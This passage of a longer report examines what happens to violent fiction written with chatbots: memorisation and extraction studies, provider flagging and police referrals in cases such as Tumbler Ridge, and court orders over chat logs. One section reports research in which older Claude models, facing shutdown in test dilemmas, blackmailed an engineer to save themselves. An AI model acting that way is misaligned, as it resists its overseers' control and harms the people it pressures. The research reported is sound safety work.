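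The effect of training depends on how the provider uses the chapter. If it serves as example text, training makes the model more likely to write that chapter in answer to that prompt. If Ruth had compared two versions and picked one, her choice could become preference data. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which replies people like, and the provider then trains the chatbot to write replies that this model scores highly. The provider could also keep the chapter as an example of fiction for training a safety classifier, which outputs only a score and so could not reproduce the chapter.

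Ruth can't tell which of these uses, if any, her chapter was put to. Christakis recommends that providers publish their safeguards against regurgitation (a model repeating its training text) and say how much risk remains. Until they do, outsiders have to estimate the risk from experiments.

### How researchers measure memorisation

Memorisation means that a model has stored training text closely enough to reproduce it. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* describes the strictest version, in which a long passage must match the training data exactly. The best-known example of this comes from The New York Times's December 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI. A 127-page exhibit showed GPT-4 continuing articles from their opening sentences, often word for word. Studies from before 2025 also established that models memorise more when they are larger, when a text appears more often in training,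 and when the prompt contains more of the original.

In recent experiments, researchers usually plant made-up secrets in the training data, so they know exactly which secrets the model was trained on and how often. They can then test for extraction by giving the model the words that came before a secret and checking whether it produces the secret.

Membership inference is a more sensitive test. It looks for signs that a model predicts a text more accurately than similar texts that were not in its training data. The usual score, AUC, is the chance that the test ranks a text from the training data above one from outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

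Researchers can also rank the true secret among all the possible ones by how likely the model thinks each is. They call the result exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

With 10,000 possible four-digit codes, exposure is 13.29 if the model ranks the right code first and 1 if it ranks it 5,000th.

Whether a model appears to have memorised a text can depend on the test. In *Hubble*, a project that trained models to study memorisation, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found that a model was measurably familiar with Wikipedia passages that had appeared four times in its training data, but their extraction test detected nothing until the passages had appeared 16 times.

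### How much repetition it takes

Wei and colleagues came closest to testing stories, because they planted short passages from little-known books. They repeated each passage between 0 and 256 times and used models with one or eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in data for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset.

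| Experiment | Model | Planted text | Copies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens | Book passages | 1, 4, 16, 64 | AUC of 0.54, 0.56, 0.73, 0.996 |
| Noor and colleagues | 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned | Email addresses and phone numbers | 1, 5, 10, 50 | 0%, 36%, 90%, 98% extracted |
| Shilov and colleagues | 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 100 books | Passages of 100 tokens | 1, 10 | AUC of 0.59, 0.90 |

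Passages that appeared once in the training data were almost indistinguishable from passages that weren't in it, but those that appeared 64 times could be distinguished almost perfectly. Detecting that a passage was in the training data is not the same as extracting its text. The extraction figures from Noor and colleagues look more alarming, partly because a phone number is much shorter than a page of fiction. The researchers also supplied the exact words that came before each secret, and the models went through the training data three times, so they were trained three times on even a single copy.

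The amount of repetition needed varied widely between models. In a larger version of the same experiment, one model revealed 64% of its secrets at ten copies, while another was near zero at ten and reached 62% at fifty. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found a smaller effect when they planted strings in the original training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Going from one copy to 16 doubled the measured risk for strings made of rare tokens, the kind the model memorised most easily.

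In the Hubble experiments, the larger model memorised text after fewer repetitions, but increasing the training data from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens weakened memorisation on nearly every test. Commercial models are bigger and train on far more text, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

The timing of the text also matters. When Wei and colleagues planted a text only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten it. The risk from late text depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model and which many developers reduce as training goes on. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at OpenAI in which late secrets left the strongest trace when the rate stayed constant and the weakest when it fell.

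### Ruth's words and the chatbot's words

The OpenAI experiments also bear on which parts of a chat a model is likely to remember. In a common form of fine-tuning, the model reads the user's prompt but training scores it only on the reply. Schwarzschild and colleagues added 64 made-up bank customers to about 10,000 training examples, each customer with a four-digit reference code that always appeared in the reply. In some runs the prompt also contained the code, and in others it had "[redacted]" instead.

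When the prompt contained the code, the model learned to copy it. Even after 64 repetitions, the typical code ranked at about chance level once it was hidden. When the prompt didn't contain the code, the model had to learn it, and by 16 repetitions the typical code ranked first out of 10,000.

If a provider trains on chats this way, the details Ruth supplied are probably safer than the ones the chatbot invented. Suppose she asks for a captive called Daniel who used to manage a garden centre. The model can copy both facts from her prompt into the reply, so it can produce them with little memorisation. It is more likely to retain details the chatbot made up, such as the brand of padlock, which Ruth presumably doesn't mind others knowing.

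Incomplete de-identification could undo this protection. If software removed "Daniel" from her prompt but missed it in the chapter, it would recreate the redacted condition, in which the model memorised most. Something similar could happen if the provider split a long chat and separated the chapter from the prompt that introduced him. The protection would also disappear if a provider trained on whole transcripts, including the user's side.

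Results from customer-service chats are less reassuring. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers models trained to book restaurants and hotels. These models keep a running summary of what the customer wants, and the researchers tried to recover summaries from the training data. When they knew nothing about a summary beforehand, up to 67% of their best guesses at single details were right, as were up to 26% of their guesses at a complete summary. When they already knew part of a summary, they got over 70% of complete summaries right in the best case.

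These percentages measure how many guesses were correct, not how much of the training data leaked. The attack also needed the model's probabilities for each word, which some services hide. But the model did retain some customers' details from training, partly because the training data repeats each booking at every turn of the conversation. A long role-play could have the same problem, since one chat could produce forty training examples that all mention the same hero.

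### One story told once, another told 300 times

Ruth asks for her cellar chapter once. Owen, another invented user, asks for a scene in which a lighthouse keeper starves his assistant. He regenerates it 300 times with small changes, much as the heaviest WildChat users did with their favourite scenes.

Owen's versions aren't identical, but a model can learn from near-copies. Shilov and colleagues compared ten exact copies of a 100-token passage with ten versions that each had some tokens replaced. Replacing four tokens lowered the AUC only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.87. Replacing 32 lowered it to 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a single copy. Later work by the same group, described in Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), found that near-copies with a tenth of their text changed kept 60–80% of the effect of exact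 copies.

We assume that each of Owen's versions differs by about a tenth, that each counts as a separate chat, and that the provider trains on a random share of all chats. In the last column, we count a near-copy as 60–80% of an exact copy, which is a rough conversion.

| Share of chats used | Chance that Ruth's chapter is included | Owen's versions included, on average | Worth in exact copies |
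|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3 | About 2 |
| 10% | 10% | 30 | 18–24 |
| 100% | 100% | 300 | 180–240 |

On the curve for book passages, detecting Ruth's single copy would be close to guesswork even if the provider used every chat. Detecting Owen's story would also be close to guesswork if the provider used 1% of chats, but it would be clearly better than guessing at 10% and almost perfect at 100%. A model is therefore much more likely to reproduce Owen's story than Ruth's, unless the provider's filters remove his near-copies first.

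A stranger would still be unlikely to get the whole scene. Chatbots tend to reword a story more heavily than this example assumes, so the names, the premise and perhaps a favourite opening line would appear in the training data far more often than any one paragraph. The model would most plausibly repeat those parts. Rewording may also protect Owen less as models improve. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, report that texts with the same meaning, such as translations, act more like exact copies as models become more capable. Wei and colleagues recovered personal facts from a model trained on biographies only in paraphrased form, so a model might also retain a story's plot without its exact sentences.

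Ruth's risk may also depend a little on Owen's habits. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added heavily repeated secrets to the training data of an image-reading model, secrets that appeared only once became easier to detect. The typical one moved from roughly 1,200th to 160th place among 20,000 candidates. That is still far from recovery, and the secrets all had the same format, unlike two stories by different people. But the result means an experiment with one planted story could underestimate the risk when a model trains on many.

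### From planted secrets to real chatbots

In these experiments, researchers recovered planted codes, booking records, and contact details from a test dataset. None of these is a known case of a consumer's private chat resurfacing because a chatbot had trained on it.

Such a case would be hard to confirm. The chatbot wrote Ruth's chapter, so it might write something very similar for a stranger with a similar prompt, even if no model had been trained on hers. An exact match wouldn't prove it either. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated an earlier experiment in which a model completes passages that never appeared word for word in its training data, and their model succeeded 74% of the time. Better evidence would be a detail that came from Ruth and that nobody else would think of, such as Daniel's limp together with the argument about the parking space, in a reply to someone who had mentioned neither.

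Commercial chatbots may also have memorized more text than they normally produce. According to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), models trained as chatbots rarely produce training text under the standard tests. But when a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public developer service, the altered model produced pieces of New York Times articles that it had learned before the fine-tuning. Ordinary ChatGPT users would not have been using that altered version, but the result shows that a chatbot's failure to repeat a text is poor evidence that the model no longer retains it.

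A provider could reduce the risk with differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise. Noor and colleagues made 9,600 attempts to extract secrets from models trained this way, and none succeeded. However, the models performed worse. The 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 87% to 74% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The method also protects examples one at a time, so its formal guarantee is weaker for Owen, whose story is spread over hundreds.

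### What a model might learn from thousands of stories

A model can learn from a story without remembering its text. The clearest evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's attempts to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI system about to be shut down can save itself by blackmailing an engineer.

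The researchers suspected that the models were treating the test as the opening of a dramatic story and playing the AI as science fiction often portrays it. They had a model write about 12,000 stories in which AIs behave well. Most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail, and many were about ordinary but difficult conversations. Adding them to training documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour in the tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with using the documents alone. In further experiments on a smaller model, the benefits of this kind of document training lasted through later rounds of training.

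This is good evidence that fiction can change how a model behaves well beyond the situations in the stories. It is weaker evidence that science fiction caused the original problem, because the researchers added good stories rather than removing the bad ones and retraining. They are unsure what made the stories work, and think any collection showing AIs as kind and ethical might have worked.

Training on dark fiction does not necessarily make models worse. The Anthropic stories were about AI characters, so a model might learn from them how it should act. Ruth's narrator is human, and a model trained on many novels has already learned from plenty of fictional murderers and from the way such books present them. Training on her chapter might teach it only to write a frightening chapter when someone asks for one.

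On the other hand, Kutasov and colleagues think their stories helped partly because they narrated the characters' inner lives and reasons for acting. Ruth's chapter does the same for a torturer, in the first person, and in a chat transcript it appears as the chatbot's own reply. If training made the chatbot less distinct from the characters it plays, stories like this would be an obvious possible cause. Preference data raises a similar worry, because users who reward the cruellest version of a scene could push the model towards crueller writing for everyone.

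*Teaching Claude Why* didn't test stories like Ruth's. A provider could test them by training two copies of a model, one with its users' crime and horror stories and one without, and comparing how the copies treat people who ask for something unrelated. Both copies would need the same amount of fiction, or the experiment might measure the effect of training on less fiction. Even if the copies differed, removing Ruth's chapter alone would almost certainly make no measurable difference.

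## Cases in which violent chats were reviewed by staff or reported to police

A model trained on Ruth's chapter is very unlikely to recite it to a stranger, but a single flag could lead to a reviewer seeing it. In rare cases, the company then contacts the police. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, which has described its procedure and has had to explain some of its decisions after the press reported them.

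### How a flag can lead to the police

OpenAI's April 2026 statement lists classifiers, blocklists and reasoning models among the tools that can flag a chat. If one of them flags Ruth's cellar chapter, the reviewer should also see the prompt in which she asked for a chapter, and can dismiss the flag if the prompt resolves the concern. If the reviewer decides that Ruth broke the rules on violence, OpenAI can close her account, ban any others she has and try to stop her from opening new ones, though she can appeal.

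Most cases that end in a ban go no further, even when the ban is for violence. OpenAI investigates more closely only a small number of cases that suggest serious real-world harm. Staff then rate the overall risk against set criteria, with help from mental-health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. The company notifies the police when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. It applies this test flexibly and doesn't require a victim, a weapon and a date, because a user may never mention all three. Experts in OpenAI's legal team make these judgements, according to testimony by its head of strategic risks policy, Brian Fishman, reported in HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. Fishman was giving evidence to a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in 2024.

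The April statement mentions fiction, but it doesn't promise that reviewers will dismiss a flag once a user has called a text fiction. Such a promise would be easy to abuse, since someone planning an attack could type "this is for a novel" as easily as Ruth typed that the chapter was just for her. The reviewer has to judge from the rest of the transcript whether the label is true. That is easier for a novelist with forty chapters and an outline than for Ruth, who has one scene and no stated purpose beyond reading it.

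ChatGPT's safety summaries are notes that carry warning signs from one chat to the next, and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in more than 4,000 internal evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Those are good scores, but a note about fiction could be nearly accurate and still very misleading if it mentioned a captive without saying that the captive was a character in a novel. OpenAI describes the notes as a guide for ChatGPT's replies and doesn't mention showing them to reviewers.

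Since late 2026, the chatbot can also act before any reviewer does. According to the French article *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*, rules OpenAI announced in October let ChatGPT end a conversation when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously hurting someone. Under the same rules, the company can suspend an account after several such endings. A system that gives weight to repetition might classify Owen as fixated because he regenerated his lighthouse scene 300 times. The rules also bar ChatGPT from reconstructing past mass attacks for any reason, so a novelist can't get help with the details of a real shooting by explaining that it is for a book.

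In the same announcement, OpenAI published its first count of referrals, which was more than 200 between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and no count of arrests or charges. It also didn't break the total down by country or type of threat. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for users' content in the first half of the year, a period twice as long, so OpenAI may now be volunteering information about its users more often than governments demand to see their chats.

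A Community Safety Report is due in early 2027, with updates every six months. It will contain anonymised examples of violence-related chats, but OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing the number of bans or of chats that ChatGPT ended. Without an error rate for referrals, readers won't know how many of the 200 people were planning anything.

It is harder to say when other companies would call the police. Their policies let staff read chats, but that permission doesn't establish when they would report one. Ruth can look up how long Anthropic keeps a flagged chat, but she can't tell whether the same chapter would be more likely to be reported to the police if she wrote it with Claude than with ChatGPT.

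Other companies face the same decisions. The Southport Inquiry received a list of more than 30 cases in which attackers had allegedly used AI, with eleven different models among them. The think tank Tech Against Terrorism found that ChatGPT refused 48% of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, while other models refused 80%. But a chatbot's refusal rate doesn't show how often its company reports users to the police.

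### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenarios of gun violence. OpenAI's systems flagged the account for human review. About a dozen employees discussed the chats, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs months before*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. The managers decided against it. OpenAI banned the account for breaking its usage policy but saw no credible and imminent plan for violence.

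On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in the town of Tumbler Ridge. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local secondary school before killing herself. At least 25 other people were injured. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW.

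Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that the company would refer the same account if it were discovered today. Outside experts had helped OpenAI loosen its criteria. O'Leary dates this work to "several months ago", which suggests at least part of the revision came before the killings. By then OpenAI had closed the case, and O'Leary doesn't mention any search through older bans for accounts that would meet the new criteria.

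The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. A ban protects other people only if the user can't come back, and it may also remove the company's best way of seeing what a dangerous person is thinking.

Tumbler Ridge is the most important case for anyone who writes violent fiction, but outsiders can't yet tell how much the flagged chats resembled fiction. The press reports call them "scenarios". British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleges that Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT to plan the massacre, and it wants the conversation logs made public. If the logs read like preparations, OpenAI had set its threshold too high, and a lower one would have little effect on ordinary writers. But if they read like stories or role-play, a rule strict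 enough to catch her would also have caught many people who wrote similar things and harmed nobody.

The dozen employees also lacked information that the police might have found. Van Rootselaar had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox and joined online discussions about gun videos. Neither would prove much alone, since many teenagers play violent games. Unlike a reviewer at a chatbot company, a police officer could have considered both alongside the chats and asked whether she had access to a gun.

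### Strasbourg, Florida and Brazil

In three other cases, OpenAI did contact the authorities.

On 3 April 2026 a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg asked ChatGPT how to get a Glock pistol to kill an agent of the CIA, Mossad or the French security service. OpenAI told the FBI, which reported it to Pharos, the French police platform for illegal online content. A tactical police unit arrested him within hours. Flash's *Παρακολουθεί η OpenAI τις συζητήσεις μας με το ChatGPT;*, a Greek article that draws on the French newspapers Le Parisien and Le Figaro, gives the fullest account. Libertatea's *Un bărbat a vrut să testeze dacă inteligența artificială îl spionează*, a Romanian article, says instead that the FBI found the message, and adds that the police found no weapon.

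The man said he had only wanted to test how closely the AI was monitored. The prosecutor dropped the case the next day because the man had only asked a chatbot a question. The man had a history of mental illness and went into psychiatric care. His explanation may have been true, or he may have thought of it after the police arrived. People do run such tests. The AI Incident Database's page on Tumbler Ridge lists a Mother Jones article whose author simulated planning a mass shooting to see how ChatGPT would respond.

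If the man was telling the truth, he learned that the system worked, but was arrested by armed police. If he wasn't, the police may have prevented violence or helped get a sick man into hospital. Either way, his messages gave OpenAI stronger grounds for its decision than most fiction would, because he asked for a real weapon and gave a real purpose, without a fictional story. Ruth's request differs in both respects.

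The evidence in the Florida case was much stronger. From March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. He planned to wait by her car and shoot her when she came back from volleyball practice. "I will kill her by the end of this month," he wrote, as quoted in Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. In May, the FBI passed OpenAI's report to the local police, who identified the woman and learned that he had been sending her anonymous texts since they broke up.

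Waldvogel and De Vynck report that the police charged him with stalking and making electronic threats based on both those texts and his chats, and used the chats to show that the threats were credible. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years of probation, two of them with electronic monitoring. He was arrested two months after his first threats, and the published accounts don't show how much of that time passed before OpenAI noticed the threats.

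Even in this case, some of what he typed was apparently untrue. He told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). People can lie or boast to a chatbot while meaning the rest of what they write, so a reviewer who found that one claim was false would have been wrong to dismiss the whole conversation as fantasy.

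OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who had talked to ChatGPT over two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. Waldvogel and De Vynck, who like Rijo rely on BBC reporting, describe a plan to hire a hit man to kill both the farmer and his son. Brazilian police held him for 54 days and released him in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and the case is still in dispute.

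His lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Nobody outside the case can check whether the replies would help him, but when a chat is fiction, leaving them out could be decisive. In role-play, the chatbot often sets the scene. If it writes "The guard falls asleep. What do you do?" and the user answers "I take his keys and cut his throat", the user's message alone doesn't show that the victim is a character in a story. A provider that refers a chat to the police should send both sides, because the police can't judge what kind of conversation it was from one.

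### Ten planners in a million sessions

These cases became public because something happened afterwards, so they don't show how often referrals are right. A calculation with invented numbers shows why mistakes are hard to avoid.

Imagine a million sessions of violent writing, ten of them by people who are really planning an attack. An automated test catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

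planners flagged = 10 × 0.90 = 9

others flagged = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flag in 1,100 identifies a planner, even though the test classifies about 99% of all sessions correctly. A test that caught every planner would add only one to the nine already caught. Reducing the rate of wrong flags from 1% to 0.1% would help far more, because about 9,000 fewer harmless sessions would be flagged.

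OpenAI doesn't call the police about every flag, so who gets reported also depends on the later stages, human review and a closer investigation. In the table below, each of these stages keeps 90% of the planners who reach it. The last two columns show what happens to everyone else at different error rates for each stage.

| After this stage | Planners left | Others left, if people wrongly keep 1% | Others left, if people wrongly keep 10% |
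|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | 9 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Human review | 8.1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Investigation and referral | 7.3 | 1 | 100 |

At the lower error rate, seven out of eight referrals would concern someone planning violence, compared with about one in fifteen at the higher rate. The higher rate may be more accurate for fiction, because the stages are likely to make the same mistakes. A vivid first-person chapter can mislead a reviewer for the same reason it misled the classifier, and the investigator starts from the same text. Extra stages help most when they add new information, such as whether the person in the story exists.

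The process would also miss almost three of the ten planners. OpenAI could catch some of them by loosening its test, as it did after June 2025, but it would also report more harmless people to the police. The increase depends on how many people write things that fall between the old and new thresholds, which OpenAI could estimate by applying both tests to the same flagged chats.

In this example, a reviewer reads one in 100 harmless sessions, and at most one in 10,000 leads to a referral. If Ruth's chapter were as likely to be flagged as the average violent session, a reviewer would be at least 100 times more likely to read it than the police would be to contact her. A long torture scene may well be more likely than average to be flagged.

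### Whether companies should report more

Some of the people who see flagged chats want OpenAI to report more of them, including employees other than those who discussed Van Rootselaar's account. *OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Wells, describes staff objecting when the company didn't alert the police about users who had described plans for real violence. It also covers ChatGPT role-playing mass shootings.

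People who favor reporting argue partly that a missed threat can do far more harm than a mistaken report. If OpenAI reports someone harmless, an officer may visit and leave, but if it fails to report a killer, people may die. They also argue that the company doesn't need to be sure before it calls, because it is only asking police to look into the person, and police are better placed to do that since they can check records and talk to the family.

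A tactical unit arrested the man in Strasbourg, although he had committed no offence that the prosecutor thought worth pursuing. Armed police sometimes hurt people, and those in a mental-health crisis are at particular risk. A French police chiefs' union praised the operation but acknowledged that it raised a question about constant, unnoticed surveillance. If users come to expect police visits, some will stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts. These could include novelists and people whom ChatGPT might have calmed down or steered towards help.

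These objections are partly about how police respond to a report. A lower threshold for reporting would be easier to defend if most referrals led to a conversation with a local officer, but OpenAI doesn't control the response. It can state how certain it is, send the complete transcript and point out any sign that the text is fiction. Even then, the report may go through the FBI and a foreign ministry before it reaches someone who decides whether to send a tactical unit.

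A good test would also give more weight to links with the real world than to how violent the writing is. The Florida man wrote about a real woman in a place she actually went to, and he was contacting her. Ruth's chapter could be far more gruesome without any such links. It would be more concerning if Daniel, the captive, were based on her former boss, with the same limp and office. Even then, almost no one who writes a revenge story about a boss acts on it. But if Ruth had also asked ChatGPT what time Daniel leaves the building, a reviewer would have good reason to worry, even if she had called it research for chapter two.

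Role-play by teenagers is harder still, because a school shooting in a game can be set in the player's own school. In these cases, OpenAI has an option short of calling the police. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that parents who have linked their account to a teenager's receive a notification if the teenager breaks the rules on violent threats or acts. Parents can't read the conversations, so they have to ask what the teenager was writing, but they at least know whether the teenager has been acting strangely and whether there is a gun in the house. The option doesn't work if the accounts aren't linked, and it could make matters worse if the story is about the parents.

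### What the law requires

American law requires online services to tell the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children about apparent child sexual abuse material they find, but the law does not cover plans to shoot someone. OpenAI sent the center 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times its rate of police referrals over violence. Part of the gap exists because software can match known images against a database, but there is no database for checking whether a user will attack someone.

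In its documents, OpenAI treats referrals over violence as its own decision. O'Leary's letter refers to "our threshold" and offers Canada voluntary commitments, including direct contacts for the police, better detection of banned users who return and further work on the referral criteria. Canada's AI safety institute later gained access to OpenAI's protocols and began a report on them. According to coverage listed by the AI Incident Database, Global News presented the case as a chance for Canada to consider requiring AI companies to report similar cases to the police. British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest.

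Courts may change companies' behaviour without a new law. Seven families affected by the Tumbler Ridge shooting sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 29 April 2026, alleging that the company was negligent and knew of the danger eight months before the attack. British Columbia's lawsuit asks OpenAI to pay for a new secondary school and mental-health services. If the families or the province win, other providers will have a strong reason to report cases they are unsure about.

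A company that wanted to avoid lawsuits would report too many people rather than too few, unless the rules also required it to publish how many referrals turned out to be mistaken. The family of someone who died can show a court what the company knew and when, whereas a writer visited by police over a horror story might never find out who reported her, and her loss would be an unpleasant evening. Any reporting duty would need to specify whether a company must report violent fiction, and what it may do when it isn't sure.

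### The people who read the chats

Besides safety staff, contractors may read Ruth's chats to help improve the models. A contractor checking quality might read the cellar chapter and grade whether the chatbot followed the prompt and whether the dialogue is good, without considering, as a safety reviewer would, whether Ruth is dangerous.

Reading such material all day can be harmful. In January 2023 TIME reported on workers in Kenya who labeled violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could train a filter for ChatGPT. They worked for Sama, an outsourcing firm under contract with OpenAI. All four workers TIME interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred. Four interviews are too few to show how common such harm is, and the passages included accounts of child abuse, so they may have been worse than most chatbot fiction. But the workers' accounts suggest that text can harm moderators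 even without images or video.

Reading 10,000 flagged sessions from the imaginary million, at five minutes each, would take one person more than 800 hours, or about 21 working weeks. Almost everything in them would be harmless to the public, but much of it could be as grim as Ruth's chapter. Better classifiers would spare reviewers much of this reading, as would a rule letting them stop once they are sure a text is fiction.

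## Court orders and warrants for chat logs

OpenAI can choose whether to report Ruth to the police, but it must comply if a judge orders it to keep her chapter or hand it over. The largest such orders so far came in a copyright dispute that doesn't involve violent fiction.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build ChatGPT. Other newspapers, publishers and book authors have brought similar cases, and a federal court in Manhattan is handling them together. The newspapers also claim that ChatGPT's replies reproduce their articles, and they wanted to see users' chats to prove it.

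### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2025 the newspapers complained that OpenAI was deleting possible evidence. On 13 May Ona Wang, the magistrate judge overseeing the exchange of evidence, ordered the company to keep, until further notice, all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order included chats that users had asked OpenAI to erase, and its wording was broad enough to cover temporary chats.

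OpenAI objected that the deleted chats would add nothing useful to the tens of billions it still had, and that the newspapers were asking the court to disregard users' privacy based on speculation. Three days later, Wang (2025) stood by her decision in an *Order*. At a hearing in January, she had imagined a user who gets around the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If many users did that, the remaining chats would understate the copying, even if there were billions of them. Wang didn't know how many people behaved this way, and she invited both sides to propose a way to check whether deleted chats differed from the rest.

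The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

OpenAI's chief operating officer, Lightcap (2025), wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT but not to the versions for large organisations and universities. It did not affect business customers whose prompts OpenAI never stores, because there was nothing to preserve. OpenAI held the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

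OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The following month, OpenAI said it would continue to store some chats from April to September because the Times still wanted them kept, though none from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. If Ruth had written her chapter in the United States in June 2025 and then deleted it, OpenAI could have kept a copy long after the usual 30 days, even though the chapter no longer appeared in her account.

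### Twenty million chats

The newspapers also wanted to examine a sample of older chats. They proposed 1.4 billion in May 2025, later asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes these as a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, so they are separate from the chats preserved in 2025.

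In October 2025 the two sides disagreed over how much of the sample the newspapers could see. OpenAI wanted to search it for chats related to the newspapers' articles and hand over only those. The newspapers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the chats would qualify, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI (2025) argued in a court filing that the rest were irrelevant to whether ChatGPT copied articles and came from people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

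Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She wrote in her *Order* of 7 November that the company had not explained why de-identification and the court's existing confidentiality rules were inadequate. She also pointed to a case in which Anthropic had to give music publishers five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered those records voluntarily, so the judge in that case had never weighed users' privacy against a demand for the records. That seems a fair objection to the precedent, but Wang stood by her decision in December, and Stein affirmed it on 5 January 2026.

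*OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) summarises the judges' reasons. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Fair use depends partly on whether the new product harms the market for the original, and chats that contain no newspaper text can help answer that question because they show what people use ChatGPT for.

By that reasoning, a chapter like the one Ruth wrote for herself would become evidence about a market. It would probably help OpenAI against the newspapers, since people don't generally buy newspapers to read fiction. But it might hurt OpenAI against the book authors, because a reader who wants a frightening story could have bought a book instead.

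Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but found those interests sufficiently protected because the sample was small compared with everything OpenAI stored, the company had de-identified it, and a protective order limited what the lawyers could do with it. He also rejected OpenAI's comparison with an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls, because ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company. Users did share their chats voluntarily, but the surveys suggest that few of them were thinking of a lawsuit at the time.

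OpenAI complied. It had said that only the newspapers' outside lawyers and their technical consultants would see the chats, and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes controls meant to stop them from copying or printing irrelevant material. The number of chats also offers some protection, because lawyers will presumably search them with software and read very few. At one minute per chat, reading all 20 million would take one person about 160 working years. Someone who reads a chat may still recognise the writer from the details of a story that remain after names are removed.

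### What share of all chats this is

OpenAI's figure of "tens of billions" of stored chats is too vague to give the sample's exact share of them, but it is enough to set limits on that share. The table uses three possible totals. The last column assumes that Owen created his 300 versions of the lighthouse scene in separate chats, and that the sample was drawn evenly from everything OpenAI stored.

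| Total chats stored | 20 million as a share | 108 million as a share | Chance that the 20 million include at least one of Owen's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 0.1% | 0.54% | 26% |
| 50 billion | 0.04% | 0.22% | 11% |
| 90 billion | 0.02% | 0.12% | 6% |

Lee gives the share as 0.5%, but that would mean OpenAI had only four billion chats. The true share is probably 0.1% or less.

A single chat had at most about a one in a thousand chance of being selected, but a heavy user could easily have had at least one chat in the sample. People who used ChatGPT between December 2022 and November 2024 faced somewhat higher odds than the table gives, because the total includes chats from outside that period. Anyone who started later had no chats in the sample, so Ruth's chapter, written in 2026, can't be among the 20 million.

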